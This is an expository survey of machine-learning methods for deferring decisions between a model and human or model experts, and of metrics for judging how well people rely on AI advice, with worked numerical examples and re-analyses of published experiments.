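A developer usually starts with past cases that record the input, the right answer and the expert's answer. The most direct method is to train one model to predict the right answer and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then give each case to either the first model or the expert, whichever has the higher estimated probability of being right. With unlimited data and models flexible enough to learn anything, this method finds the optimal rule.

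A classifier of limited complexity can perform worse if it is trained on all cases, including those the expert will handle. Mozannar and Sontag describe data with two groups of cases, where the expert is always right on the larger group. A classifier restricted to a straight line fits neither group if it is trained on both. The developer would do better to let it ignore the larger group, which the expert will handle, and fit the smaller one. Finding that solution requires training the classifier and the deferral rule together.

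It is very hard to train them together by directly minimising the *deferral loss*, the total penalty on past cases. Training makes many small changes to a neural network's internal numbers, each in the direction that lowers the loss. But a small change usually leaves every decision as it was, so the deferral loss stays flat and there is no direction to follow. When a decision does change, the loss jumps. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) note that minimising the deferral loss is computationally intractable for most families of models.

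Developers therefore use a *surrogate loss*, a smooth penalty that training can lower gradually and that should lead to the same decisions. *Predict Responsibly* (2018), by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, introduced learning to defer. Its surrogate weights the model's loss by the probability of keeping the case and the expert's loss by the probability of passing it on. Mozannar and Sontag extended this surrogate to more than two classes and found that it can lead to the wrong rule. In one of their tests, the system trained with it never deferred, because the model's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, making the model look better everywhere.

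#### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "defer" as one more class. For the fact-checking model, the classes become "accurate", "inaccurate" and "defer". The model gives each a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into three probabilities that add up to 1. Training then goes through the past cases and adds up two penalties:

- minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer, for every case;
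- minus the logarithm of the probability on "defer", only for cases that the expert got right.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, each class ends up with its true probability divided by 1 + e, and "defer" ends up with e/(1 + e). For a sentence with a 70% chance of being accurate, the results are:

| Expert's chance of being right | "Accurate" | "Inaccurate" | "Defer" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
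| 95% | 0.359 | 0.154 | 0.487 | Defer |
| 60% | 0.438 | 0.188 | 0.375 | Answer "accurate" |

Every entry in a row has the same divisor, so choosing the largest entry always matches the optimal rule when there is no fee. A more general version of the loss in the same paper allows for fees. The method needs only one extra output on an existing network.

#### What the guarantees promise

A surrogate loss is *Bayes-consistent* if minimizing it over all possible models also minimizes the deferral loss. The extra-class loss was the first surrogate for learning to defer with this property. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and no restriction on the model, so it doesn't apply to the straight-line classifier in the two-group example.

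*Realizable H-consistency* applies to some limited families of models, where H is the family that training can choose from, such as all straight lines. If some model in H makes no errors with the expert's help, then minimising the surrogate loss over H must also lead to a model that makes no errors with that help. Neither guarantee implies the other, because realizable H-consistency assumes that H contains a perfect solution, while the other guarantee assumes that H contains every possible model.

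The extra-class loss lacks realizable H-consistency, and its two penalties may explain why. When the expert gets a case right, the system could defer, but putting all its probability on "defer" leaves none for the right answer and makes the first penalty infinite. The loss therefore keeps pushing the model to learn cases it will never have to decide.

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues proposed adding the two probabilities together before taking the logarithm, so that the loss on a case is zero when the model puts all its probability on good options. They proved realizable H-consistency but couldn't establish whether their loss was also Bayes-consistent. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it is, and gave a wider family of losses, some of which have both properties for any fee.

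In a 2020 experiment, Mozannar and Sontag generated 200 artificial datasets with two groups each, gave the expert the best possible rule for one group, and allowed only linear models. With the standard extra-class loss, the system did no better than one with separately trained models. When they dropped the first penalty on cases that the expert got right, the system was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the separately trained one.

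Joint training can also help when data are scarce. In another of their tests, a simulated expert recognised five of ten kinds of image perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the extra-class method was right on 70.1% of images and separate training on 62.3%.

### Several experts

With several experts, the system compares the model's confidence, m, with each expert's chance of being right minus that expert's fee, and picks the option with the highest value. Suppose the model's confidence is 80%, and two experts have chances of 90% and 86% with fees of 0.08 and 0.02. The system should choose the second expert, whose value is 0.84, compared with 0.82 for the first expert and 0.80 for the model.

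Mao and colleagues (2025) study two versions of the training problem. In the single-stage version, the model and the deferral rule are learned together. In the two-stage version, only the rule is learned because the model already exists, which suits an institution that buys its model. Earlier loss functions for several experts were Bayes-consistent but not realizable H-consistent when the penalty for deferring to an expert was that expert's error rate. Mao and colleagues give loss functions with both properties, although the two-stage version requires further assumptions when there are more than two experts.

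The experts can also be other models. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose among models with different running costs. It uses the same penalty, which is 1 for an error plus the cost of whichever model answers. A *flat router* chooses a model from the question alone. A *cascade* starts with the lowest-cost model and decides after each stage whether to try the next one, so its penalty includes the cost of every model it has used.

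Suppose the penalty is 0.02 for running a small model, 0.10 for running a large one, and 1 for a wrong answer. The large model is right on 90% of questions. The small model is right 95% of the time on one kind of question, which makes up 60% of the total, and 50% of the time on the rest, but only its output reveals which kind a question is. A flat router should send everything to the large model, for an average penalty of 0.20. A cascade can run the small model first, keep its answer on the first kind, and send the rest to the large model. This lowers the average penalty to 0.13, even though the cascade sometimes runs both models.

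#### The case against extra classes

Most losses for several experts add an extra class for each expert. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that this design causes most of these losses' problems. The probabilities of the possible answers have to add up to 1 because exactly one answer is right, but the experts' chances of being right don't have to, because several experts can be right at once. Putting answers and experts in one list makes them compete for the same probability.

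If the sentence has a 70% chance of being accurate and one expert is right 60% of the time, "accurate" gets 0.438 and "defer" gets 0.375. With ten identical copies of that expert, the divisor rises from 1.6 to 7, so "accurate" gets 0.100 and each copy gets 0.086. The right decision is the same, but a much smaller estimation error can now reverse it. Adding experts also distorts training. If six of eight experts are right about an image, that image counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary training, so training gives the most weight to the easy cases that everyone gets right.

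When several experts are right, a method called PiCCE rewards only the one with the highest current score. This removes the extra weight, but training then lowers the scores of the other experts who were right, so a specialist who is excellent on a few rare cases may never be assigned them.

Montreuil and colleagues propose using separate parts of the network to estimate the probability of each answer and each expert's probability of being right. The experts' probabilities don't have to add up to a fixed total. The system then applies the optimal rule to these estimates. Their loss is Bayes-consistent, and this guarantee doesn't weaken as experts are added if the weight on each expert's term in the loss stays the same.

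One experiment tested this on photographs in ten classes, with simulated experts who were each right on at most about 70% of the images. The experts were redundant, in that whenever a weaker one was right, so were all the stronger ones. The model alone was right on about 91%. As the number of experts rose from 8 to 32, the accuracy of the system with the original extra-class loss fell from 81.5% to 71.2%, because it passed more images to experts who were less accurate than the model. With separate estimates, accuracy stayed at about 92%.

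The loss from Mao and colleagues that has all the theoretical guarantees did worst in this test. The model trained with it deferred on every image, which gave 70% accuracy. When the model gives little probability to any good option, this loss produces only a small gradient to correct it, and training never recovered. Consistency describes the minimum of a loss, so it doesn't help if training doesn't get near that minimum.

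The drawback of separating the estimates is that the part of the loss that trains the classifier ignores who the experts are and what they are good at. In the two-group example, a straight-line classifier would again try to fit both groups. Separate estimates therefore seem better for large networks with many experts, while a small model with one strong expert may gain more from specialising.

### An experiment with human labels

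Montreuil and colleagues also compared the losses on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and horses, with labels from about 2,700 online workers. They trained a neural network on 50,000 other photographs and kept it fixed. For each loss, they trained only a final layer, which either classifies a photograph or defers to one of the annotators. They used 6,000 of the labelled photographs for training, 2,000 for choosing settings and 2,000 for the final test. They drew 5, 10 or 20 annotators at random from the workers who had labelled at least 200 photographs, and repeated each draw five times.

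The results with 20 annotators were as follows. The last column is the model's accuracy if it had to answer every photograph.

| Training loss | System accuracy | Share the model answers | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 96.1% | 53% | 88.9% |
| A yes-or-no question for each class and annotator | 95.6% | 34% | 89.0% |
| PiCCE | 95.3% | 40% | 89.0% |
| Original extra classes | 95.1% | 18% | 74.2% |
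| Mao and colleagues' loss | 94.8% | 0% | 4.5% |
| No annotators | 88.8% | 100% | 88.8% |

The losses differ little in accuracy. The best two are half a percentage point apart, and results varied by about that much from one draw of annotators to another. Workload differs much more. With separate estimates, the annotators label 470 of every 1,000 photographs, compared with 817 under the original extra-class loss, and the system makes slightly fewer errors.

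Most of the "human" labels in the experiment, however, are almost certainly artificial. With about 50 labels per photograph and 2,700 workers, the average worker labelled fewer than 200 of the 10,000 photographs, and Montreuil and colleagues filled in each annotator's missing labels from class frequencies. Guesses based only on how common each class is would be right about one time in ten, but deferring on every photograph gives 94.8% accuracy, so the filled-in labels probably depend on the true class. The experiment then compares the losses fairly but gives weak evidence about which photographs real people find hard.

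An earlier test by Mozannar and Sontag on the same photographs largely avoids this problem. They simulated a typical annotator by drawing one of the labels people had given each photograph. This annotator was right 95.2% of the time, and their system 96.3%. The system let the model label 52% of the photographs, and the model was right on 99.2% of those. It follows that the annotator would have been right on about 97% of the photographs the model labelled, and was right on about 93% of the rest. The system therefore improved accuracy by about one percentage point over the annotator alone and roughly halved the annotator's work.

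Separate training reached only 95.1% accuracy in that test, no better than the annotator alone. This appears to contradict the newer result, possibly because Mozannar and Sontag's version trained two whole networks, one of them on only 5,000 photographs with human labels, while the newer method makes both estimates from the same network. Sharing a network may matter more than the choice of loss.

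High accuracy can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Mozannar and Sontag trained systems to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets, with a simulated expert. Harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged more often than other harmless tweets, and the gap in rates was 0.226 for the model, 0.03 for the expert and 0.449 for a separately trained system that chose between them. An institution therefore has to check the whole system for unequal treatment, even if it has already checked the model and the expert.

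### Choosing the expert's advice as well

The methods above take each expert's information as given. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let the system also choose what extra information to buy for the expert, such as documents found by a search. The system must choose both the expert and the information before seeing what that information contains. The best policy finds, for each expert, the source with the lowest expected error plus fee, including the option of no advice, and then picks the expert with the lowest total.

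Suppose documents cost 0.05 and the experts charge nothing.

| Expert | Error without documents | Error with documents | Penalty with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The system should choose expert A and get the documents, for a penalty of 0.10. If it chose the expert before deciding whether to get the documents, it would pick B, who is better without them, and the penalty would be 0.12.

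A natural training objective for this problem multiplies a penalty for the choice of expert by a penalty for the choice of advice. Montreuil and colleagues prove that it can lead to the wrong expert. Suppose one expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. One version of the objective scores each expert at twice the square root of the product of her two losses, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The system then picks the second expert, because the first expert's score includes her high loss with advice, even though the system would never have given her advice.

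Their own method uses one expert without advice as a reference. It estimates how often each option fails when the reference is right and when it is wrong, then averages the two rates, weighted by how often each situation occurs. If an option fails 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, and the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, the option's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. This makes better use of training data when advice is expensive, because the reference's answers are available for every past case, including those for which nobody bought advice.

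The measured gains are small. On a fact-checking task in which three language models could receive passages from a search, error plus fees averaged 0.576, compared with 0.584 for an extra-class loss at the same fee level. On a fraud-detection task, the figures were 0.253 and 0.258. These results come from the same development data used to choose the settings, so they may be slightly optimistic. All the experts were programs, and advice may change a person's accuracy less predictably.

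### Deciding alone or together

Every method so far has one party decide each case alone. This can lose points, as the earlier example shows. There, the model is right on 90% of sentences and the reviewer on 80%, with independent errors, β = 4 and r = 0. Always using the model earns 0.50 points per sentence, and always using the reviewer earns 0. If each one's accuracy is the same on every sentence, the best deferral rule never calls the reviewer, so it also earns 0.50. Answering only when the two agree earns 0.64.

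Deferral misses this gain because it selects who will decide before the reviewer has read the sentence. It then uses only that one answer, so it can't use the information in a disagreement between the model and the reviewer.

The loss can be much larger than 0.14 points. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) describe a task with four equally likely answers. In medical terms, a patient's vital signs narrow four diagnoses down to two, and the patient's history narrows them to a different pair, with only one diagnosis in both. A model that sees only the vital signs is right half the time, and so is a doctor who knows only the history. The system will therefore be right half the time whichever of them it chooses, while someone with both pieces of information is always right.

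But combining answers takes more of the expert's time. In the reviewer example, she must read every sentence to earn the 0.64 points. If reading a sentence takes effort worth more than 0.14 points, the institution should use the model alone. With c = 0.2, answering only when she and the model agree earns 0.44 points after subtracting her effort.

Deferral does better when the system can identify the cases each party handles well. Suppose half the sentences are technical and half conversational. The model is right on 98% of the technical sentences and 82% of the conversational ones, and the reviewer is right on 70% and 90%. Their averages are still 90% and 80%, and their errors are independent within each kind of sentence.

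| Policy | Sentences the reviewer reads | Payoff before effort | Payoff with c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the model | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always use the reviewer | 100% | 0 | −0.20 |
| Answer only when they agree | 100% | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Defer on conversational sentences | 50% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Ask her about conversational sentences, and answer those only when they agree | 50% | 0.78 | 0.68 |

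Deferral now does better than the policy of answering only when the model and the reviewer agree, even before counting the reviewer's effort, because it ignores her on technical sentences, where her disagreement is usually a mistake. The last policy is better still. It uses the reviewer on the same sentences as deferral but also compares her answer with the model's, which takes no extra effort.

Pugnana and colleagues call this approach *learning to ask*. One model predicts from x alone, and an enriched model predicts from x and whatever the expert provides, such as a label, a test result or a statement of how sure she is. If the expert can handle only a limited share of cases, the best policy is to ask her about those where her input is expected to reduce the loss most. Deferral is the special case in which the enriched model repeats the expert's prediction. In their experiments, asking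 did better than deferring when the expert provided richer information than a label.

Before counting effort, an ideal combination is never worse than ideal deferral, because it can always ignore one of the answers. Deferral still loses little or nothing in two situations. If the expert already has all the model's evidence and uses it perfectly, the model's answer adds nothing to hers. If nobody knows how often the two make the same mistakes, combining their answers is risky. In the 90% and 80% example, the payoff from combining could be as low as 0.40, while the payoff from deferral stays at 0.50 because the deferral rule needs only each party's accuracy on each kind of case. Nalisnick and colleagues add that deferral passes on each party's answer unchanged, so it preserves whatever calibration the answer had.

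The value of an expert's time also changes with her workload. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a language model passes cases to experts with limited capacity, and the fee for deferring depends on how many cases are already waiting. For the sentence about a common drug, the nurse is right 95% of the time and the model 70%, a gap of 0.25, so the system should defer when the fee is 0.04 but keep the sentence if a long queue raises the fee to 0.30. The system in that paper also has to learn its deferral rule as it runs. It gets feedback only on the cases it defers, and only after an expert has finished with them, so if it keeps too many cases, it is slower to learn that it should defer more.

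## Measuring a person against the ideal decision-maker

Most researchers judge how well people use a model's advice by looking for *appropriate reliance*, accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They call accepting wrong advice *over-reliance* and rejecting right advice *under-reliance*. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) give a strict version, in which a person complements a model by following its recommendations if and only if they are correct.

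Nobody can use this definition as a rule when deciding, because a person who knew whether the advice was right wouldn't need the advice. The question is whether researchers should still use the definition to grade people afterwards.

### Grading by outcomes

Suppose a reviewer and a model disagree about whether each of 100 sentences is accurate, so exactly one of the two is right each time. Given her evidence, the model has a 0.8 probability of being right on each of 60 "strong" sentences and a 0.3 probability on each of the other 40, the "weak" ones. She earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and she can't abstain.

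Her best policy is to accept the model's answer on the strong sentences and override it on the weak ones. On average, she will be right on 48 of the 60 and 28 of the 40, or 76 in total. Under the usual definition, she still fails 24 times, though she could have avoided these failures only by knowing the truth. She over-relies 12 times, when the model is wrong on a strong sentence, and under-relies 12 times, when it is right on a weak one.

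*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found three sets of labels. Ten experiments used the traditional view, ten used the "appropriateness" view that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, and two used the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues. The labels for disagreements between the person and the model are as follows.

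| Her first answer | Model's advice | Her final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
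| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

The appropriateness view excludes cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, because her final answer doesn't show whether the advice influenced her. But every label in the table still depends on whose answer turned out to be right.

Researchers who take the appropriateness view usually report two rates, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person switches to the model's answer when the model is right and her first answer was wrong. *Relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps her answer when she was right and the model is wrong. Both would be 1 for someone who always knew the truth. The reviewer with the best policy scores 0.80 (48/60) on the first and 0.70 (28/40) on the second.

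Grading by outcomes can also lead to contradictory conclusions. Suppose another reviewer accepts the model's answer on 80 of the 100 sentences, chosen at random. She is right 56 times but would have been right 60 times if she had accepted every answer, which suggests that she trusts the model too little. But she accepts wrong advice 32 times and rejects right advice only 12 times, which suggests that she trusts it too much. Guo and colleagues point out this contradiction in published studies where teams do worse than the model alone and researchers attribute most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice.

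Counting failures also ignores how serious each one is. Accepting an answer with a 48% chance of being right is nearly as good as overriding it, while accepting one with a 5% chance is a serious mistake. If both answers turn out wrong, each counts as one case of over-reliance.

When there are more than two possible answers, a person can accept all the right advice, reject all the wrong advice and still do badly, because after rejecting a wrong answer they have to find the right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people who each work with a model to sort images into 1,000 classes. Both can tell perfectly whether the model is right and rely on it accordingly, but one person-model team is right 82% of the time and the other 55%. Fok and Weld call the usual test of reliance "outcome-graded" and suggest that researchers either grade the person's strategy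 instead or drop the term "appropriate reliance". They consider the team's overall performance a better objective.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo and colleagues grade the strategy. They treat the person's own answer and the model's answer as two recommendations, and the decision as a choice between them. One person can give the first recommendation and also make the final choice. Their method uses three quantities:

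- The *reliance level* is how often the person follows the model when the two recommendations differ.
- The *rational baseline* is the better of two fixed policies, always following the model and always following the person.
- The *rational benchmark* is the expected payoff of the ideal person when she sees the case and both recommendations and chooses between them case by case.

In the example, the baseline is 0.60 and the benchmark is 0.76, so anyone choosing case by case can gain at most 0.16. The ideal person's reliance level is 60%, which Guo and colleagues define as the appropriate level for everyone facing the same task. By this definition, a person over-relies if their level is higher and under-relies if it is lower, regardless of the outcomes.

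To find out why a person falls short of the benchmark, they calculate one more payoff. They imagine an ideal person who must follow the model exactly as often as the real person did, but can choose in which cases. This ideal person ranks the disagreements by how much better the model's answer is expected to be, and accepts from the top of the list until she reaches the required number. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

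- *reliance loss* = benchmark − best payoff at the person's reliance level;
- *discrimination loss* = best payoff at the person's reliance level − the person's actual payoff.

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The next table shows both losses for five reviewers.

| What the reviewer accepts | Reliance level | Payoff | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
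|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 strong sentences | 60% | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| A random 60 | 60% | 0.52 | 0 | 0.24 |
| The 60 strong and 20 of the weak | 80% | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0 |
| A random 80 | 80% | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| All 100 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0 |

The reviewer who accepts a random 60 has the ideal reliance level but scores lower than she would by always following the model. The reviewer who wrongly accepts 20 weak sentences scores 0.68, because she knows which sentences are strong. The split also resolves the earlier contradiction about the reviewer who accepts a random 80. She follows the model more often than the ideal person would, but she loses more from following it in the wrong cases than from following it too often.

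Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark so they can compare losses across tasks. Accepting a random 60 then has a discrimination loss of 1.5, meaning the reviewer loses one and a half times what choosing case by case could have gained. If the gap is very small, dividing by it makes even minor losses look very large.

Measuring the loss in payoffs is better than comparing reliance levels. If the model were right in half the disagreements and nothing distinguished one case from another, every reliance level from 0% to 100% would yield a payoff of 0.5. Someone's reliance could then be far from any "appropriate" level without lowering their payoff.

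A manager could still wrongly conclude from the split that a reviewer with no reliance loss is accepting the right number of sentences. The reviewer who accepts a random 60 has no reliance loss, but as long as she can't tell strong sentences from weak ones, each extra acceptance adds 0.2 points on average, so she should accept all 100. Her score would rise to 0.60, and the whole remaining loss would become reliance loss, because someone who accepts everything no longer chooses which cases to accept. Both losses measure distance from an ideal person, but the best next step for a real one depends on what she can learn to distinguish. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that measures to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

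Schoeffer and colleagues make a similar distinction between the quantity and the quality of reliance. For questions with two answers, they write the model's accuracy as the share of right answers accepted plus the share of right answers overridden, and the final accuracy as the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers overridden. Subtracting one from the other gives a simple result:

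final accuracy − model's accuracy = share of correct overrides − share of mistaken overrides

The reviewer who accepts the strong sentences and 20 weak ones overrides the model 20 times. She is right 14 times and wrong 6 times, so she gives 8 more correct answers than the model. A person can improve on a model while over-relying on it if more than half of their overrides are correct.

The same accuracy can also result from different behaviour. Suppose the score of the reviewer who accepts a random 80 rises from 0.56 to 0.60 after training. She may have started accepting every answer, or she may still override 20 but now choose 12 of them from the weak sentences, instead of the 8 expected by chance. She has become better at recognising wrong advice only in the second case.

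### Estimating the benchmark

To calculate these quantities from past cases, a researcher needs the evidence in each case, the person's answer before seeing the model's advice, the model's answer, the person's final answer and the correct answer. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary study in which 200 people each predict whether 20 defendants will be re-arrested, first alone and then with a model's advice, giving 4,000 observations.

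The baseline is the average score of the model's answers or of the people's own answers, whichever is higher. For the benchmark, the researcher groups cases with the same evidence and the same pair of recommendations. In each group, the ideal person follows whichever recommendation earned more on average.

This works if each group is large. Suppose instead that each group has only five disagreements, and the model's true chance of being right is 50% in all of them. By chance, one side will be right more often in every group, by 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. An ideal person who follows that side in each group will appear to be right 69% of the time, although no policy can be expected to do better than 50%.

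The problem is worst when every case is unique, as with written reviews or medical images. Each group then has only one member, so a researcher who treats her sample as the true distribution gives the ideal decision-maker the correct answer to every case. In the example with 100 disagreements, the benchmark would be 1.00 instead of 0.76.

Such an estimate also distorts the split. If the benchmark is 1.00, the best payoff at an 80% reliance level is 0.80, because the ideal person accepts all 60 right answers and only 20 wrong ones. The reviewer who accepts the strong sentences and 20 weak ones then appears to have a discrimination loss of 0.12, although she has none. Even the reviewer with the best possible policy appears to have a discrimination loss of 0.24, because the researcher is again comparing her with somebody who knows the outcomes.

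Guo and colleagues therefore use this estimate only as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they sort the evidence into clusters of similar cases and find the better recommendation for each cluster. Decision-makers could always ignore the differences within clusters, so the true benchmark can't be lower than the best payoff achievable using the clusters alone. Too many clusters would bring back the original problem, so they check the estimated payoffs on cases they left out when forming the clusters. They also repeat the calculations on random resamples of the data to see how much the results vary.

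A researcher has to calculate the best payoff at a given reliance level separately for each participant. Suppose one reviewer accepts 40 strong sentences and nothing else, and another accepts all 60 strong sentences and 20 weak ones. They score 0.64 and 0.68, so their average reliance loss is 0.10. A researcher who pooled their answers would miss that loss, because their average reliance level is the ideal 60%.

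The method also requires the person's own answer from before she saw the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many workplaces show the advice from the beginning, and that a first answer can influence the final one because people tend to stick to it. Without first answers, a researcher has to use the answers of people who worked without the model, and those people may have disagreed with it on different cases.

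### Three experiments examined again

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three well-known experiments. Their main results use the upper limit for the benchmark, and an appendix repeats the analysis with clusters.

#### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some groups saw only examples or highlighted words, while others also saw the model's answer, in some cases with an explanation or a statement of the model's accuracy. Lai and Tan concluded that people made better decisions and accepted more advice when they got more help. They did best when they saw both the model's answer and its accuracy.

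In the new analysis, people in all five groups that saw the model's answer did worse than they would have by always following it. The benchmark was only slightly higher than the score from always following the model, because the model was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also using people's answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and models can do better together. A comparison with people working alone would not have revealed this, because a strong model can improve people's decisions even when they contribute nothing useful.

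People who saw the model's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw a heatmap, which highlights the words behind the model's answer, but their discrimination loss was smaller. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the model was better than they were. This can't be the whole explanation, because the figure was the same for every review and so couldn't distinguish between them. It might have helped indirectly, if people who knew that the model was usually right overrode it only on reviews where their own evidence was strongest.

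#### Law school questions

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose a model about as accurate as the participants, so that neither would dominate. One of their tasks used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, an admission test for American law schools. Participants saw the model's answer with no explanation, an explanation of its top answer, explanations of its top two answers, or one or two explanations depending on the case.

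People and model together did better than either alone in every group, but explanations did not measurably improve their joint performance. The explanations raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so the original authors suspected over-reliance on the model.

Guo and colleagues confirm that people followed the model more often than the ideal decision-maker would. But this reduced their performance very little, and nearly all of their shortfall was discrimination loss. Both findings can hold if, in the extra cases where people accepted the advice, accepting was almost as likely to be right as overriding. For example, someone who accepts 20 answers that each have a 48% chance of being right, when overriding would have had a 52% chance, loses an average of 0.8 right answers.

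The participants also gained only a small part of what was available above the baseline. This conclusion is less secure when it rests on the upper-limit estimate, which overstates the available gain and can make luck appear as discrimination loss. But when Guo and colleagues used clusters in the appendix, they still found considerable room for improvement, and discrimination loss was still the main problem. If they are right, telling people to trust the model less would have helped little, and explanations should focus on showing where the model tends to succeed or fail.

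#### Predicting re-arrest

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) showed people profiles of defendants that listed their demographics, current charge and criminal history. Participants estimated the probability of re-arrest and gave a yes-or-no prediction. One group saw the model's assessment immediately, while the other saw it only after making a prediction, which they could then revise. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups.

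Guo and colleagues found that the baseline was slightly higher for the group that saw the assessment immediately. The two groups had similar absolute scores, so the group that predicted first did better relative to what was possible. In the main analysis, that group had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss, so predicting first seemed to bring people's reliance closer to the right level without helping them recognise bad advice. This finding is less secure than the one about the law school questions, because the appendix appears to describe the opposite result for reliance loss, although the paper presents the appendix result as confirmation.

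They also conclude that people were better at estimating probabilities than at giving yes-or-no predictions, because the estimates scored higher on the same scale. Much of this difference comes from the scoring rule. Each answer scores 1 minus its squared error, so a wrong yes-or-no prediction scores 0, but someone who says "50%" for every defendant scores 0.75. If a defendant has a 70% chance of re-arrest, saying "70%" scores 0.79 on average and saying "yes" scores 0.70, although both answers use the same knowledge. A more useful result is that people with the model did better than people alone when they estimated probabilities, but about the same when they said yes or no.

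### Adding the option to abstain

Participants in the three experiments had to answer, and the published method has no payoff for abstaining. An extended version can let the ideal decision-maker abstain for a payoff r whenever r exceeds the expected payoff of following either recommendation. The baseline must then be the best of three fixed policies: always following the model, always following the person and always abstaining. Because r is known in advance, the new benchmark needs no further data.

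In the example with 100 disagreements, suppose a wrong answer now loses 3 points and abstaining earns nothing. Accepting earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on a strong sentence. On a weak sentence, overriding would earn 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the ideal person abstains. The benchmark is 0.12 points per sentence, compared with 0.04 if she always had to answer. Always following the model would lose 0.6 points per sentence, so the baseline is always abstaining, which earns zero.

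When people can abstain, a single reliance level is no longer enough to describe their behaviour, because two people who accept equally often may abstain at different rates. A person should therefore be compared with an ideal decision-maker who accepts, overrides and abstains as often as they do. The ideal decision-maker accepts the model's advice where it is most likely to be right, overrides it where it is least likely to be right, and abstains on the cases in between.

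A reviewer who accepts all the strong sentences and overrides on all the weak ones earns 0.04 points per sentence, which is 0.08 below the ideal. She has chosen the best sentences to accept and override at those rates, so the shortfall comes entirely from abstaining too rarely. A reviewer who accepts 60 sentences at random and abstains on the rest accepts and abstains as often as the ideal decision-maker, but she loses 0.36 points per sentence. Her shortfall of 0.48 is all discrimination loss. The calculation can also include sentences on which the reviewer and the model agree, since she may do better to abstain on some of those too.

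### What participants know and what researchers record

The ideal decision-maker knows how often the model is right for every kind of case and how its errors relate to her own. A participant who has just started using the model has had no chance to learn this. If she knows only that it is right in 60% of disagreements, accepting every answer is her best policy, and she can't be blamed for a loss of 0.16.

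The benchmark is still useful as an upper limit on how well anyone could decide from the recorded evidence. Whether a participant deserves blame for falling short is a separate question, which a researcher can investigate by changing what participants know. If telling them how accurate the model is on each kind of case removes most of the loss, they lacked that knowledge. If the loss remains, they may have had trouble using what they knew, or too little reason to make the effort. Guo and colleagues note that discrimination loss can come from misjudging the model or from misjudging oneself, and their method doesn't separate the two.

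#### A third answer

Restricting the ideal person to two recommendations makes sense when there are only two possible answers. On a multiple-choice question, the evidence might give the model's answer a 30% chance of being right, the person's first answer 20% and a third answer 50%. The published benchmark allows at most 30% on this question, so someone who chose the third answer would beat it. People estimating a quantity often settle on a figure between their own and the model's, which the method can't represent.

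Guo and colleagues remove this restriction in their later work on complementary information. The ideal person can then make any decision the task allows, including abstaining if that is an option, and treats the two recommendations only as evidence. A language model's answer can be harder to fit into either version. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that such answers can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Payoffs can give credit for a partly correct answer, but no benchmark can be defined if nobody can say what would count as a good decision.

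#### Private information

A doctor may override a model because she sees something in the patient that nobody entered in the records. A researcher who has only the records can mistake this for under-reliance.

Suppose the 100 disagreements are medical cases, and the doctor notices such a sign in 10 of the 60 strong ones. The model is right in only 2 of those 10 cases and in 46 of the other 50, so it is still right in 80% of the strong cases. She overrides the model in those 10 cases and in the 40 weak ones, so her reliance level is 50%. The ideal implied by the records is 60%, so she appears to under-rely. But she is right 46 + 8 + 28 = 82 times, which beats the benchmark of 76.

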